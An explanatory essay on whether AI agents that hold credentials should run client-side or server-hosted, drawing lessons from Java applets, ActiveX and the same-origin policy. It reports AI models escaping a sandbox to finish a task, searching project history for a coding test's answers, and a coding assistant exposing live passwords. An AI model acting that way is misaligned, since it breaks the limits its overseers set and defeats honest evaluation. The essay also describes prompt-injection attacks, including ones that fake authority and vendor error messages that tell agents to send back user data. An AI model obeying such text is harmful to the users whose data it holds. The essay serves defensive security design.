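# Client-side or server-hosted: where to run AI agents that hold credentials and private data

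## What an agent's trust boundary is and who might breach it

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model do more than answer in text. It can read mail, open web pages, run commands and change files. To do this for someone, it needs that person's passwords and private files, or something that stands in for them. Somebody therefore has to choose which machine runs the agent and which machine keeps the secrets. People usually describe this as a choice between client-side (on a device the user controls) and server-hosted (on machines a provider controls).

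Wherever an agent runs, it has a trust boundary, which is the line where a system stops assuming that code or data is safe and starts checking it. A web browser, for example, has one between itself and every page it loads. The line is harder to draw for an agent because one short task can involve text from an outsider, a private file, a password and money. When a supplier emails an invoice, the agent might read it, check it against a purchase record in a file on the user's laptop, sign in to the supplier's website and pay.

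### The parts of an agent

The model is the neural network that produces text, including requests to use tools, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The agent loop, which some companies call the harness, is an ordinary program that calls the model, carries out these requests and feeds back the results. Commands run in the execution environment, which may be a whole machine, a virtual machine or a container (an isolated group of processes on a shared machine). A credential store keeps the passwords and keys. The session log records what happened so that work can resume after a crash.

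Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the loop runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds.

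So a file that the agent opens in round three goes to the model in round four and in every later round until the loop replaces the history with a summary. In the invoice errand, that file is the purchase record.

Each of the five parts can sit on a different machine, so an agent can be client-side in some parts and server-hosted in others. OpenAI's *Architecture* documents a service in which OpenAI always runs the loop, while the customer can choose no execution environment, a sandbox at OpenAI, or the customer's own laptop or container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes separating the loop, the environment and the session log of the company's hosted service, and putting access tokens in a vault that the environment cannot reach.

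The model is the part of an agent most often hosted elsewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's machine, but according to Anthropic's *Data usage* it sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. Encryption protects them in transit, but the machine that runs the model still has to read them. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* describes the same split in a research application, where the customer installs the software on its own computers and Anthropic provides the models. A user could avoid this split with Codex, for instance, which accepts any model server that follows the right interface, including one on the user's own hardware. But "local" in a product's description usually refers to where the commands run, and what the agent reads still goes to whoever hosts the model.

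### Credentials and ambient authority

A credential is anything that proves identity to a service, such as the password for the supplier's site. An access token is a string that a service issues so that a program can act for a user without the password, often with narrower permissions, such as reading mail but not sending it. A website stores a session cookie in the browser after a successful login. Anyone who copies the cookie from the supplier's site can often use the account until the session ends, without a password or second factor. The word "secret" covers all of these as well as private data, such as the purchase record, that doesn't give access to anything.

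A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. One built for the errand might allow access to only a single folder of purchase records and the supplier's site.

Without a sandbox, an agent has ambient authority, meaning permissions it holds merely because of where it runs. If a user starts an agent from their own account to handle an invoice, it can also open their tax returns, though nobody chose to give it that access. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install on their own computers. The paper places OpenClaw's main trust boundaries where the user's input enters, where the core hands work to tools, and where the agent connects to the network. But every stage of the program runs with the full privileges of the user who launched it, so nothing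 inside the program contains a fault in any one stage.

The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component. If someone steals the read-only mail token, the blast radius includes the mailbox and potentially the user's accounts on other websites, because many websites send password-reset links by email.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to process as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The article warns web developers against equating prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web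 form runs as a database command. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The loop can label each item in the prompt, as Codex does to give text from the system or the developer a different weight from the user's. But the model only learns in training to follow such labels, and nothing enforces them. In security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C calls the language model version an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that it will ever be fixed, though ordinary confused deputies can be.

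An agent cannot ignore every instruction that arrives from outside, because some are necessary for its task. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a website that asks the agent to enter the code just sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored this request could not finish signing in.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no injected command, and the agent may be unable to check whether the approval really happened. To test this kind of attack, they wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, with one version of each pair claiming an authority that the user had never given. Two commercial-grade injection detectors could barely tell the versions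 apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They also gave the emails to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, with a request that authorised it only to read and summarise. It still replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without. The small gap suggests that the false claim had little effect, since the model often exceeded its authority without it. A version trained specifically to resist injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

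From such cases they draw an informal impossibility argument. An attacker can assert any fact that would make an action appropriate. If the agent cannot check it, a rule that accepts such claims lets the attack through, and a rule that rejects them also blocks honest senders. The argument applies only when the agent cannot check the claim. In the invoice errand it can, because the purchase record holds the supplier's old bank details, and an email announcing new ones will not match them. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, and then someone has to confirm the new details by phone.

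Stronger models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to its responses. The second figure matters more for an agent that reads email, since anyone can email it a hundred times. A review of the published defences, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), finds that they partly reduce the risk but offer no general solution, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current ways of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics. A careful designer therefore assumes that an injection will eventually succeed and considers what it could reach.

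### Five sources of harm, and the agent itself

The easiest attack is to plant malicious instructions in a page or file that the agent will eventually read, which requires no access to anyone's machine. Where the agent runs does little to prevent this, because hosted and laptop agents read the same pages and files, but it does affect what the attacker can reach afterwards. Vetting connectors is not enough either. Anthropic notes that an approved connector to GitHub, the code-sharing site, can bring malicious instructions into the model's context through a project's introductory file.

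A malicious plug-in is worse because it may bring code as well as text. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier counts of over 300 malicious add-ons on marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw users. A sandbox may not cover plug-ins. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its built-in command tool, and that tools connecting through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plug-ins, must enforce their own limits. A user can inspect a plug-in installed on a laptop and freeze its version, but a remote plug-in can change its behaviour after the user approves it.

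Even a legitimate vendor's tool can pass instructions to an agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that error replies to Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool contained instructions for agents to send back the computer's login name, the user's Git email address and the agents' own operating instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer who found the replies confirmed that the server's certificate was valid, but a valid certificate only proves where text came from, not whether an agent should obey it.

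An attacker who has infected the user's device does not need to trick the agent with prompts. Malware that runs under the user's account can read whatever the user can read, and a local agent may have gathered sensitive data in one place. Claude Code, for example, keeps its session transcripts in plain text on the laptop for 30 days by default. Moving the log and the credentials to a server takes them off the laptop, but malware can still reach the hosted agent through the login that remains there.

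Intruders can also breach the provider. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos sent AI services two million prompts containing fake secrets. The secrets existed nowhere else, so any attempt to use one meant that somebody had read the prompt. From July to November 2026, Dragos found intruders at at least three companies that host models. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Dragos* that none of the three identified companies knew until Dragos called, and that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model hosts, then dropped three providers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. A leak of this kind can affect an agent even if everything except its model runs on a laptop.

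An insider at the provider, or someone with a legal order to it, can get the same data without breaking in. There is little public evidence on insiders. The closest is also in the Dragos findings, where resellers between the customer and the model host were reading prompts, and some requests leaked even though the customer had asked for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider should not keep them. A legal order can cover whatever data the provider holds, so retention periods matter. For Claude Code, Anthropic lists 30 days as standard for business customers, five years for consumers who let the company train on their data, and a zero-retention option for some enterprises.

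Finally, wherever the agent runs, it may do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords without any attacker involved. It could not find a configuration file during a routine review, so it collected the computer's stored variables instead. Anthropic argues that the remedy is the same as for theft, which is to keep credentials out of the sandbox so that they cannot leak from it. This prevents leaks, but an agent that can use a credential it cannot see may still pay the wrong person.

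### The secrets in the invoice task

| Step | Credentials | Private data within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice in the email | Access token or session cookie for the mail account | The invoice, and any other mail that the credential opens |
| Check it against the file on the laptop | None if the agent runs under the user's account; otherwise access to the folder, or an uploaded copy | The purchase record: agreed price, supplier's bank details |
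| Sign in to the supplier's site | Password, often a one-time code, then a session cookie | Past orders, addresses, account details |
| Pay | The session cookie, plus a card number or the bank's approval | Card or account details, amount, payee |

The loop also needs its own credential to call the model at every step. The rows are not fully independent. If the supplier's site emails its one-time code, the token from the first row gives access to that code, which is half of the login in the third row.

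*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies, describes a hypothetical case close to the invoice errand. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the invoice errand.

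## Java applets and ActiveX: a server's code on the user's machine

The agencies' advice to keep agents away from sensitive data resembles a rule Sun Microsystems set in 1995 for its Java applets, when browsers had just begun to run programs that arrived with web pages. Sun denied applets access to the user's files, login name and most of the network. Microsoft soon offered an alternative, ActiveX, which gave downloaded programs full access to the machine and left the user to decide which publishers to trust.

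### How an applet reached the browser and ran

Sun called these small programs applets. An applet's author compiled it into bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine rather than a particular processor, and put it on a web server. A tag in the web page gave the bytecode's location. The browser fetched it as it would a picture, and a Java virtual machine on the user's computer ran it. According to *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025), an Inside Java article by the Java team at Oracle, which now maintains the language, most uses of Java at the time revolved around applets because early web pages could do so little without them.

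People who open a web page don't expect to run a stranger's program, so Java put three checks in the applet's way.

Before an applet ran, the verifier checked its bytecode. Java's compiler rejects programs that break the language's rules, but an attacker could skip the compiler and write bytecode by hand. Verification mattered because an applet shared memory with Java's own security code, and only the type rules kept the two apart. "The Verifier", a section of Gary McGraw and Edward Felten's 1999 book *Securing Java*, describes how the verifier traced every path through the code. It confirmed that each instruction received the right type of data, that no instruction treated a number as a memory address, and that the code did not reach into the private parts of other classes (the units from which a Java program is built). On a fast connection, this took longer than the download.

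The class loader fetched the applet's classes and kept those from different sources in separate name spaces. It also labelled each class with the loader that loaded it. When an applet referred to a class by name, the loader was supposed to search Java's built-in classes before the applet's, so that an applet could not replace a built-in class with its own version.

While the applet ran, Java's library called the Security Manager before opening a file or a network connection. The Security Manager checked the chain of calls that had led to the request, and typically blocked the request if the chain included code from the network.

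People often described Java's default sandbox as a three-layer defence. Securing Java's *The Three Parts of the Default Sandbox* calls that misleading, because an attacker who got through one layer of such a defence would still face two more. In the sandbox, each part relied on the others, and a fault in any of them broke the whole sandbox.

*Securing Java*'s "What Untrusted Java Code Can't Do" lists more than twenty prohibitions. An applet could not read, write, rename or delete a file, or check whether one existed. It could not learn the user's name, start another program or accept incoming connections. It could connect only to the host it came from, and any separate window it opened had to carry a banner marking it as untrusted. An applet on the supplier's website could therefore have displayed an invoice but could not have compared it with a purchase record on the user's laptop.

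### What three Princeton researchers found in 1996

In *Java Security* (1996), Dean, Felten and Wallach tested whether browsers enforced these limits. They examined an early test version of HotJava, Sun's own browser, and Netscape Navigator 2.0, then the newest version of the market leader. Both had flaws in almost every area the researchers looked at.

| Class of flaw | Assumption that failed | Example |
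|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Applets will share the machine fairly | An applet could freeze the browser, or wait until the user had moved to another page and then slow it down |
| Covert channels | An applet can exchange data only with its home server | Name lookups and page redirects carried messages to third parties |
| Information within reach | An applet can learn little about the user | HotJava disclosed the login name, the machine name and all environment variables |
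| Implementation errors | The browser's own settings are out of reach | An applet could send all of HotJava's web traffic through a machine of the attacker's choice |
| Interference between applets | Applets from different pages cannot affect each other | In Netscape, an applet could list and stop the threads of other applets |
| Language and bytecode | Bytecode obeys the same rules as Java | The verifier accepted code that the compiler would have rejected |

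The flaw in the last row was the most serious. It let an applet create its own class loader and use it to make two pieces of code treat the same object as having different types. The applet could then change any variable in the system, including the Security Manager's private ones.

Dean and colleagues also distinguished two-party attacks, in which the web server that delivers the applet takes part, from three-party attacks, which need no dishonest server. In a three-party attack, Charlie writes a useful applet with a hidden function, Bob likes it and puts it on his website, and the applet sends Alice's information to Charlie when she visits the site. They considered three-party attacks more dangerous because they work without Bob's collusion, and noted that such an attack might spread if many pages used the applet. A prompt injection hidden in a customer review on an honest shop's website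 works the same way.

They traced the bugs to the way Sun and Netscape had designed the system. Neither company had written a formal security policy, so nobody could say exactly what a correct implementation should do. Sun meant the Security Manager to be a reference monitor, a component that the system always consults, that attackers cannot alter and that reviewers can verify. It met none of these requirements. Programmers working on Java's library had to remember to call it, and if they forgot, Java granted access. The class loader flaw let an applet alter it. Nobody could verify it, because Sun had written it in a language with no precise definition.

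Java also kept no log that a victim could use to reconstruct an attack. The researchers concluded that the system "cannot easily be made secure" without significant redesign, though they guessed that competing systems would have done no better under the same scrutiny.

### The home-server rule

The rule that an applet may connect only to the host it came from is an early form of egress control, and it rests on the same idea as the browser's separation of websites. Dean and colleagues thought the rule itself was sound. The browsers enforced it as follows:

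1. Look up every numerical address that belongs to the name of the applet's home server.
2. Look up every numerical address that belongs to the name the applet wants to contact.
3. Allow the connection if any address appears in both lists.

The check was reliable only if the second lookup returned true addresses. Whoever owns a domain also runs, or chooses, the name server that answers lookups for it. The applet picked the name in step 2, so it could pick one in the attacker's own domain, and the attacker's name server then supplied the addresses that the browser checked. If the answer included both the applet's home address and another machine's address, the lists overlapped and the browser allowed the connection to that machine.

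This was especially dangerous inside a company. A firewall blocks connections from outside, but the applet ran on an employee's computer, so its connections came from inside. The researchers built an applet that used an old security hole in a mail program to run commands on another machine.

Sun and Netscape both issued patches, although the class loader flaw reopened the hole. The CERT Coordination Center (1996) published a security advisory that included instructions for turning applets off. Ho explains in *A note about DNS Spoofing and the Java Plugin from Sun* that the repair also caused trouble for applets that had to reach outside servers through a company's proxy, because the stricter check looked up both the name and the address for every connection.

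Two of the covert channels got past the rule without any false answers. Looking up a name sends it to the domain's name server, so an applet could hide a message in the name. In HotJava this worked even when the user had chosen "no network access". If the home server also handled email, the rule let the applet connect to it and have it send a message to anyone. A sandbox that lets an agent connect only to the supplier's site has to deal with both the data that lookups can leak and the data that the permitted site may pass on.

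### ActiveX: a signature in place of a sandbox

Microsoft's ActiveX controls were also small programs that a web page could deliver, but most contained ordinary machine code. An installed control had unrestricted access to the user's computer. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, from a book on web security, notes that a control could scan the hard drive or turn off the machine.

ActiveX relied on Authenticode, a signature system that Microsoft (1996) said would identify a program's publisher and show that nobody had altered the code since it was signed. A developer proved their identity to a certificate company such as VeriSign, paid $20 as an individual or $400 as a business, and signed the code. The browser then showed the publisher's name, and the user decided whether to run the program. Microsoft called this "accountability", because a victim would know whom to pursue.

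A signature shows who published a program, but the publisher may still be malicious. In autumn 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer in Seattle, demonstrated this with Internet Exploder, a control that shut down the visitor's computer after ten seconds. He signed the control with a personal certificate he had bought. O'Reilly recounts that VeriSign revoked the certificate after several weeks of argument, but Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revoked certificates, so the control kept working until users installed the next version. Supporters of ActiveX considered this a success because the system had identified and stopped a hostile publisher. Critics replied that it had worked only because McLain didn't hide, and that nobody would have had reason to complain about a control that quietly copied files.

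The publisher's name could also be false. In 1996, Microsoft promised that VeriSign's checks would eliminate any worry about impostors. In a later security bulletin, Microsoft warned of certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" that did not belong to it, and conceded that even a security-conscious user might accept them.

### The Quicken demonstration of January 1997

Members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, wrote an ActiveX control that manipulated Quicken, a popular program for personal finance and home banking. German television showed the control on 28 January 1997. According to the club's magazine, *Die Datenschleuder* (1997), it added a transfer to the list of payments waiting in Quicken while the user looked at a colourful web page.

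The control did not need to steal a password to get its planted payment authorised. German banks required a PIN and a one-time transaction number, but Weber-Wulff (1997) explains in *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* that a single number covered a whole batch of payments. The user would therefore authorise the planted payment the next time they sent their own.

Press reports confirm the demonstration but differ on how much the user would have noticed. American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag* reports that the control could arrive without the user's knowledge. Wingfield (1997), in *ActiveX used as hacking tool*, reports that the control was unsigned and that the user had to accept it, which lazy or frustrated people easily did. Microsoft replied that Internet Explorer's default security setting would have blocked any unsigned control. Fred Cohen, a pioneer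 of computer virus research, answered that anyone could get a signing key, and that a user who lowered the setting for one program might never raise it again.

Microsoft was right about the default, but McLain had already shown that a hostile control could have a valid signature. The club described Java's flaws as bugs and ActiveX's as a "bug by design". Sun could fix a hole in Java's sandbox, but Microsoft intended ActiveX controls to have full access to the machine.

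### Why Java's maintainers gave up the sandbox

Java's designers soon wanted applets to do more. *JEP 411*, a formal proposal to change Java, describes how applets' permissions changed (Mullan, 2021). Java 1.0 treated local code as trusted and applets as untrusted. Sun then moved towards Microsoft's model by introducing signed applets, which could use the same resources as local programs. Java 1.2 replaced this division with least privilege, in which all code started without permissions and the user or developer granted specific ones, such as reading a particular folder.

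Few people used it. A developer who only wanted to restrict which files a program could read also had to list every other permission the program needed, because there was no way to write "everything except reading files". A program that called a library often needed the library's permissions too. Many developers avoided the work by granting all permissions, which left the program unrestricted.

Meanwhile, browser makers were already dropping support for applets in 2017, according to *JEP 504* (Race, 2024). Oracle removed the applet plug-in from its own version of Java in 2018 (Mullan). Version 24 of the Java Development Kit (JDK) permanently disabled the Security Manager in 2025, and JDK 26 removed the applet interface in March 2026. Updates to JDK 8 still support applets for the few organisations that need them.

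Mullan and Buckley give the maintainers' reasons for disabling Java's Security Manager in *JEP 486*. More than 1,000 methods in Java's library had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges temporarily, for example to read the time-zone file for a program not allowed to read files. Engineers had to review every change to these methods, though hardly anyone switched the feature on. After Java 17 began warning users that the feature would be removed, the maintainers saw almost no discussion of it. They advise people to confine a Java program from outside, with a container, a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or the operating system's controls.

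Those who wanted to keep fine-grained privileges objected that these tools do a different job. A container restricts a program as a whole, whereas the Security Manager could also restrict parts of it, such as by denying network access to an image-reading library while allowing it for the rest of the program. Elasticsearch, a search engine, was one of the few applications that shipped with rules to limit its own operations. The maintainers offered no replacement for these finer controls and rejected a proposal to keep the permission checks for people who wanted to write their own rules.

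The objection is technically correct. A developer can get a similar effect by splitting a program into separate processes and confining each one, but that means redesigning the program. Still, the maintainers had about 25 years of evidence that developers would not write the detailed rules, and the protection helped very few people because most switched it off or overrode it.

### What carries over to agents

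Asking users for consent is a problem for agents, as it was for applets. HotJava asked the user to approve an applet's attempts to read or write most files. Dean and colleagues predicted that if the same applet kept asking, many people would disable security or stop reading and click "Okay" every time. They suggested that the browser show its own file dialog and give the applet access only to the file the user picks. An agent's designer could do the same for the invoice errand. The user would grant access to the purchase record by choosing it, without a separate permission prompt and without exposing the rest of the folder.

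A plug-in marketplace that verifies publishers has the same weakness as Authenticode. Verification makes it easier to find the culprit after a theft, but a verified publisher can still distribute a harmful plug-in, and a user who has approved a plug-in has little basis for judging what it will do.

Text cannot be checked the way the verifier checks bytecode. Bytecode has a fixed set of instructions, so a program can check in advance that none of them breaks the rules on types, but no such rules separate a harmless email from one that will mislead a model. The Security Manager would not have helped either, because it restricted code according to where the code came from. An agent's code usually comes from a vendor the user trusts, and the attack arrives as data. Mullan and Buckley say the same of ordinary software, writing that most current threats "involve malicious data, against which the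 Security Manager is ill equipped to defend."

The biggest difference is in what the program is for. Most applets could do their work without the user's secrets, so Sun could simply withhold them. Dean and colleagues saw where this would stop working. An applet for video calls needs the camera, the microphone and the network, which is exactly the access that an eavesdropper needs. Nearly every step of the invoice errand is like that, since any sandbox has to let the agent read the invoice and use the payment login. (Researchers in the 1990s also worked on the reverse problem, a program whose host machine might spy on it, which matters once the agent runs on a provider's computers.)

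The Quicken demonstration is therefore a closer precedent for agents than any of the applet attacks. The bank's credentials stayed secret and the bank's checks worked, but the user approved a batch without seeing everything in it. Weber-Wulff and her students considered requiring a transaction number for each transfer but decided this was impractical because banks issued only 50 numbers at a time and many small companies paid their bills in batches. A user can easily confirm the payee and amount of a single invoice on a screen that the agent does not control. A company whose agent pays its bills in batches faces the same trade-off as those small companies did in 1997, between confirming each payment and the convenience of approving them together.

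## The same-origin policy: separating websites inside one browser

Netscape Navigator 2.0, one of the two browsers that Dean and colleagues tested, also let web pages carry a simpler kind of program, scripts written in JavaScript. JavaScript code sits in the page itself and can read and change what the page shows. According to MacManus's *1996*, Netscape released the finished browser in March 1996. The browser also introduced frames, which display several documents on one page.

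Without restrictions, a hostile page could load a document from another server in a frame, perhaps one from inside the user's company, then use a script to read it and send its contents away. Netscape's guide *JavaScript Security* lists directory structures and the user's session history among the private information at risk. Netscape therefore let a script read a document only if both came from the same origin. A later Netscape manual, *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x*, dates this same-origin policy to Navigator 2.0 and says versions 2.01 and 2.02 filled gaps in it.

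The same-origin policy protects websites from each other while the user is logged in to several of them in one browser, whereas the applet sandbox protected the computer from a program. *Same Origin Policy*, a page by the web's main standards body, W3C, describes the aim as letting people visit sites they don't trust without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

### How a browser compares two addresses

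Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, set out the exact test in an internet standard. A browser works out the origin of an address as follows:

1. Take the scheme, such as `https`, in lower case.
2. Take the full host name, in lower case.
3. Take the port, a number that distinguishes the services on one machine. If the address doesn't include a port, use the scheme's default, which is 80 for `http` and 443 for `https`.

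Two addresses have the same origin only if all three parts are identical. The supplier's website from the invoice errand might use these addresses:

| First address | Second address | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|
| `https://supplier.example/orders` | `https://supplier.example:443/pay` | Yes: 443 is the default port, and the path doesn't count |
| `https://supplier.example/` | `http://supplier.example/` | No: different scheme, and so a different default port |
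| `https://supplier.example/` | `https://pay.supplier.example/` | No: different host |
| `https://supplier.example/` | `https://supplier.example:8443/` | No: different port |

Netscape's Communicator 4 would have rejected the first pair, because it treated a written-out default port as a different port.

Barth explains that the browser has to compare schemes as well as hosts because someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi can alter any page sent over unencrypted `http`. If the browser ignored the scheme, a script in the altered page could read the encrypted version of the same site. The host has to match in full because different people may control different parts of a domain. A university might run its grading system on one host and its students' home pages on another, and a student's page should not be able to read the grades. But students' pages that differ only in their paths share an origin,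 so the policy doesn't separate them.

Netscape also made an exception that let a page drop the front part of its host name so that, for example, `www.company.com` could work with `company.com`. Websites still relied on this exception more than twenty years later, when it limited how finely Chrome could separate them.

### Sending is allowed, but reading is not

The policy mostly restricts what a page can read from other sites. A page may send requests to any other site and embed that site's pictures, scripts and whole pages, but its scripts may not read the replies to those requests unless the other site permits it. Barth notes that if a browser blocked all requests to other origins, people could not follow links between sites.

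Cookies make this compromise delicate. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)*, from a company that makes web security tools, explains that the browser sends a site's cookies, including the session cookie, with such requests. Suppose someone is logged in to the supplier's site and opens a hostile page in another tab. The page can request the list of past orders, and the supplier's site will return it, but the browser won't let the page's script read it.

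A page that embeds a picture from another site can still learn the picture's height and width, which may be enough to tell whether the user is logged in there. Embedding also allows clickjacking, which web.dev's *same origin policy* describes. A hostile page combines another site's page with transparent buttons so that a click does something the user didn't intend. A site can prevent this by telling browsers which other sites may put it in a frame.

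Embedded scripts are a bigger risk because they run with the authority of the page that includes them, whichever site they came from. An online shop that loads a visitor-counting script from another company therefore trusts that company with everything on the page.

### Cross-site scripting: hostile code inside the trusted origin

The policy assumes that a site's owner chose every script on the site's pages. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page on an honest site. Many sites display text from outsiders, such as customer reviews. If a site inserts this text carelessly, the browser may run part of it as code. The script then has the site's origin and can read whatever the site's own scripts can, which in Barth's example includes the user's medical records. Barth calls this a case of ambient authority because the script gets its permissions from the page's address.

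Browsers can't easily solve this by giving the scripts on one page different permissions. The Communicator manual explains that any script on a page can redefine another script's functions. Because of this, when Netscape let developers sign scripts to request extra privileges, it gave each page only the privileges shared by the signers of all its scripts. If any script on the page was unsigned, the browser treated them all as unsigned.

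The main defence is for the site to convert any characters that have a special meaning in a web page before it displays an outsider's text. As with SQL injection, this works because the browser follows fixed rules about what counts as code. In case the site's programmers forget to do this somewhere, the site can also send a content security policy with the page, which lists the sources from which the browser may run scripts. A strict policy also blocks scripts written directly into the page, which is where injected ones usually end up. The site's developers have to move or label their own scripts to comply, and a policy with too many exceptions protects very little.

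A site can also block scripts from reading its session cookie, while the browser still attaches the cookie to requests. An injected script then can't steal the cookie, but it can still place orders as the user while the page is open. Keeping an agent's credentials outside its sandbox has the same limit, because a compromised agent can still make requests that use them.

### Cross-site request forgery: a request the user never meant

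Many sites assumed that a request with a valid session cookie came from a user who meant to send it. But browsers attached the cookie no matter which page had caused the request. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page uses the browser as a confused deputy, making it send a request that takes an action, such as making a payment or changing the delivery address. The attack works even though the page can't read the reply.

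A site can protect itself by putting an unpredictable value, called a request token, in each of its forms and rejecting any submission that lacks it. A hostile page can't include the right value because the same-origin policy stops it from reading the form. This protection fails if the site has a cross-site scripting flaw, since an injected script can read the form like any other script on the site.

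Tokens only work if developers remember to use them, so browsers added a more general defense. A site can give a cookie the SameSite attribute, which tells the browser to leave the cookie out of requests that other sites trigger. The common "lax" setting, which Chrome now applies by default, still sends the cookie when the user follows a link, because otherwise they would arrive logged out. Services that work inside other sites' pages, such as some embedded payment forms, have to opt out of this restriction.

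A "site" is broader than an origin. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* defines it by the scheme and the registered domain, so `login.example.com` and `www.example.com` belong to the same site. SameSite cookies therefore don't help if an attacker controls another part of the same domain.

### Spectre: reading the memory of one's own process

Until 2018, browsers relied on their own code to keep websites apart. They displayed pages in renderer processes, and the operating system kept these processes from accessing the user's files or each other. But one process often held pages from several sites, and a hostile page could bring another site into its process by opening it in a frame.

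The Spectre attack broke the assumption that software checks can protect data from untrusted code in the same process. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. They discard the results of a wrong guess, but the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses and use them to infer data it isn't allowed to read. Researchers showed that ordinary JavaScript could do this without exploiting a bug in the browser.

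In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) compare three responses to the attack. Browser makers first made their clocks less precise, but attackers can build other clocks or amplify the timing difference until a coarse clock can measure it. Browser makers also changed how browsers translate JavaScript into machine code, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and could not stop every variant of the attack. The third response, Site Isolation, which Google's Chrome team had already been developing for other reasons, gives each website its own processes. Because a script may be able to read everything in its process, other sites' data is kept in different ones.

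Separate processes were not enough, because a page can still embed content from other sites. A hostile page could request another site's account data as if it were a picture. The browser would fail to display it, but the data would already be in the page's process. Chrome therefore also checks replies from other sites before they reach the process, and blocks those it can confirm are web pages or common data files. This filter blocks less than 1% of replies. A privileged part of the browser keeps saved passwords and releases each one only to a process that belongs to the matching site.

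Chrome turned on Site Isolation for desktop users in July 2018. In 2019, Chrome extended a limited form to Android, covering sites where users enter passwords, according to the Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019). The project had taken five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code.

To measure the overhead of Site Isolation, Reis and colleagues compared two equal-sized groups of Windows users, with and without it, over two weeks in October 2018. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each process was smaller, so the browser's median total memory use rose only from 610 to 685 megabytes. Across users, memory use increased by between 9% and 13%. In laboratory tests of single pages, the increase reached 89% for a page that needed ten processes. The field figure is the better guide to everyday memory use, because a browser with several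 tabs open can share a process between pages from the same site.

Reports of bugs that let one site read another's data fell from nine in the six months before Site Isolation launched to two in the six months after, and Site Isolation limited the harm from those two. But Site Isolation separates sites rather than origins, because up to 13.4% of page loads used Netscape's old exception for shortened host names. It also leaves images and video from other sites unprotected, and it relies on the operating system and the processor to stop one process from attacking another.

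### Programs on the user's own machine

Many programs run a small web server that only programs on the same computer can reach, at an address called localhost. Sign-in helpers and developers' tools do this so that a web page can communicate with them. Printers and routers run similar servers for everyone on the local network. Programmers often gave these services weak checks or none, because they assumed that only the user, or someone nearby, could reach them.

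But the user's browser can reach them too, and the same-origin policy lets any page on the internet send requests through it. Hubert Chao, a Chrome engineer, wrote in June 2025 that public websites could abuse the browser as a "confused deputy" with access to the user's network and local software. MDN's *Local network access*, a guide for web developers, describes a common attack in which a website changes the settings of the user's router, often by using an unchanged default password. The router can then send the user to imitation websites.

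The ban on reading replies doesn't fully protect local services either. The policy compares host names, and the owner of a domain can change which machine its name refers to, as in the applet attack of 1996. If a hostile site's name starts to refer to the user's computer, the origin stays the same, and the browser lets the page read what the local program returns. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026) describes how a website could use this to run commands on the user's computer through Transmission, a file-sharing program, and more recently through MCP Inspector, a tool for testing the connections between models and plug-ins.

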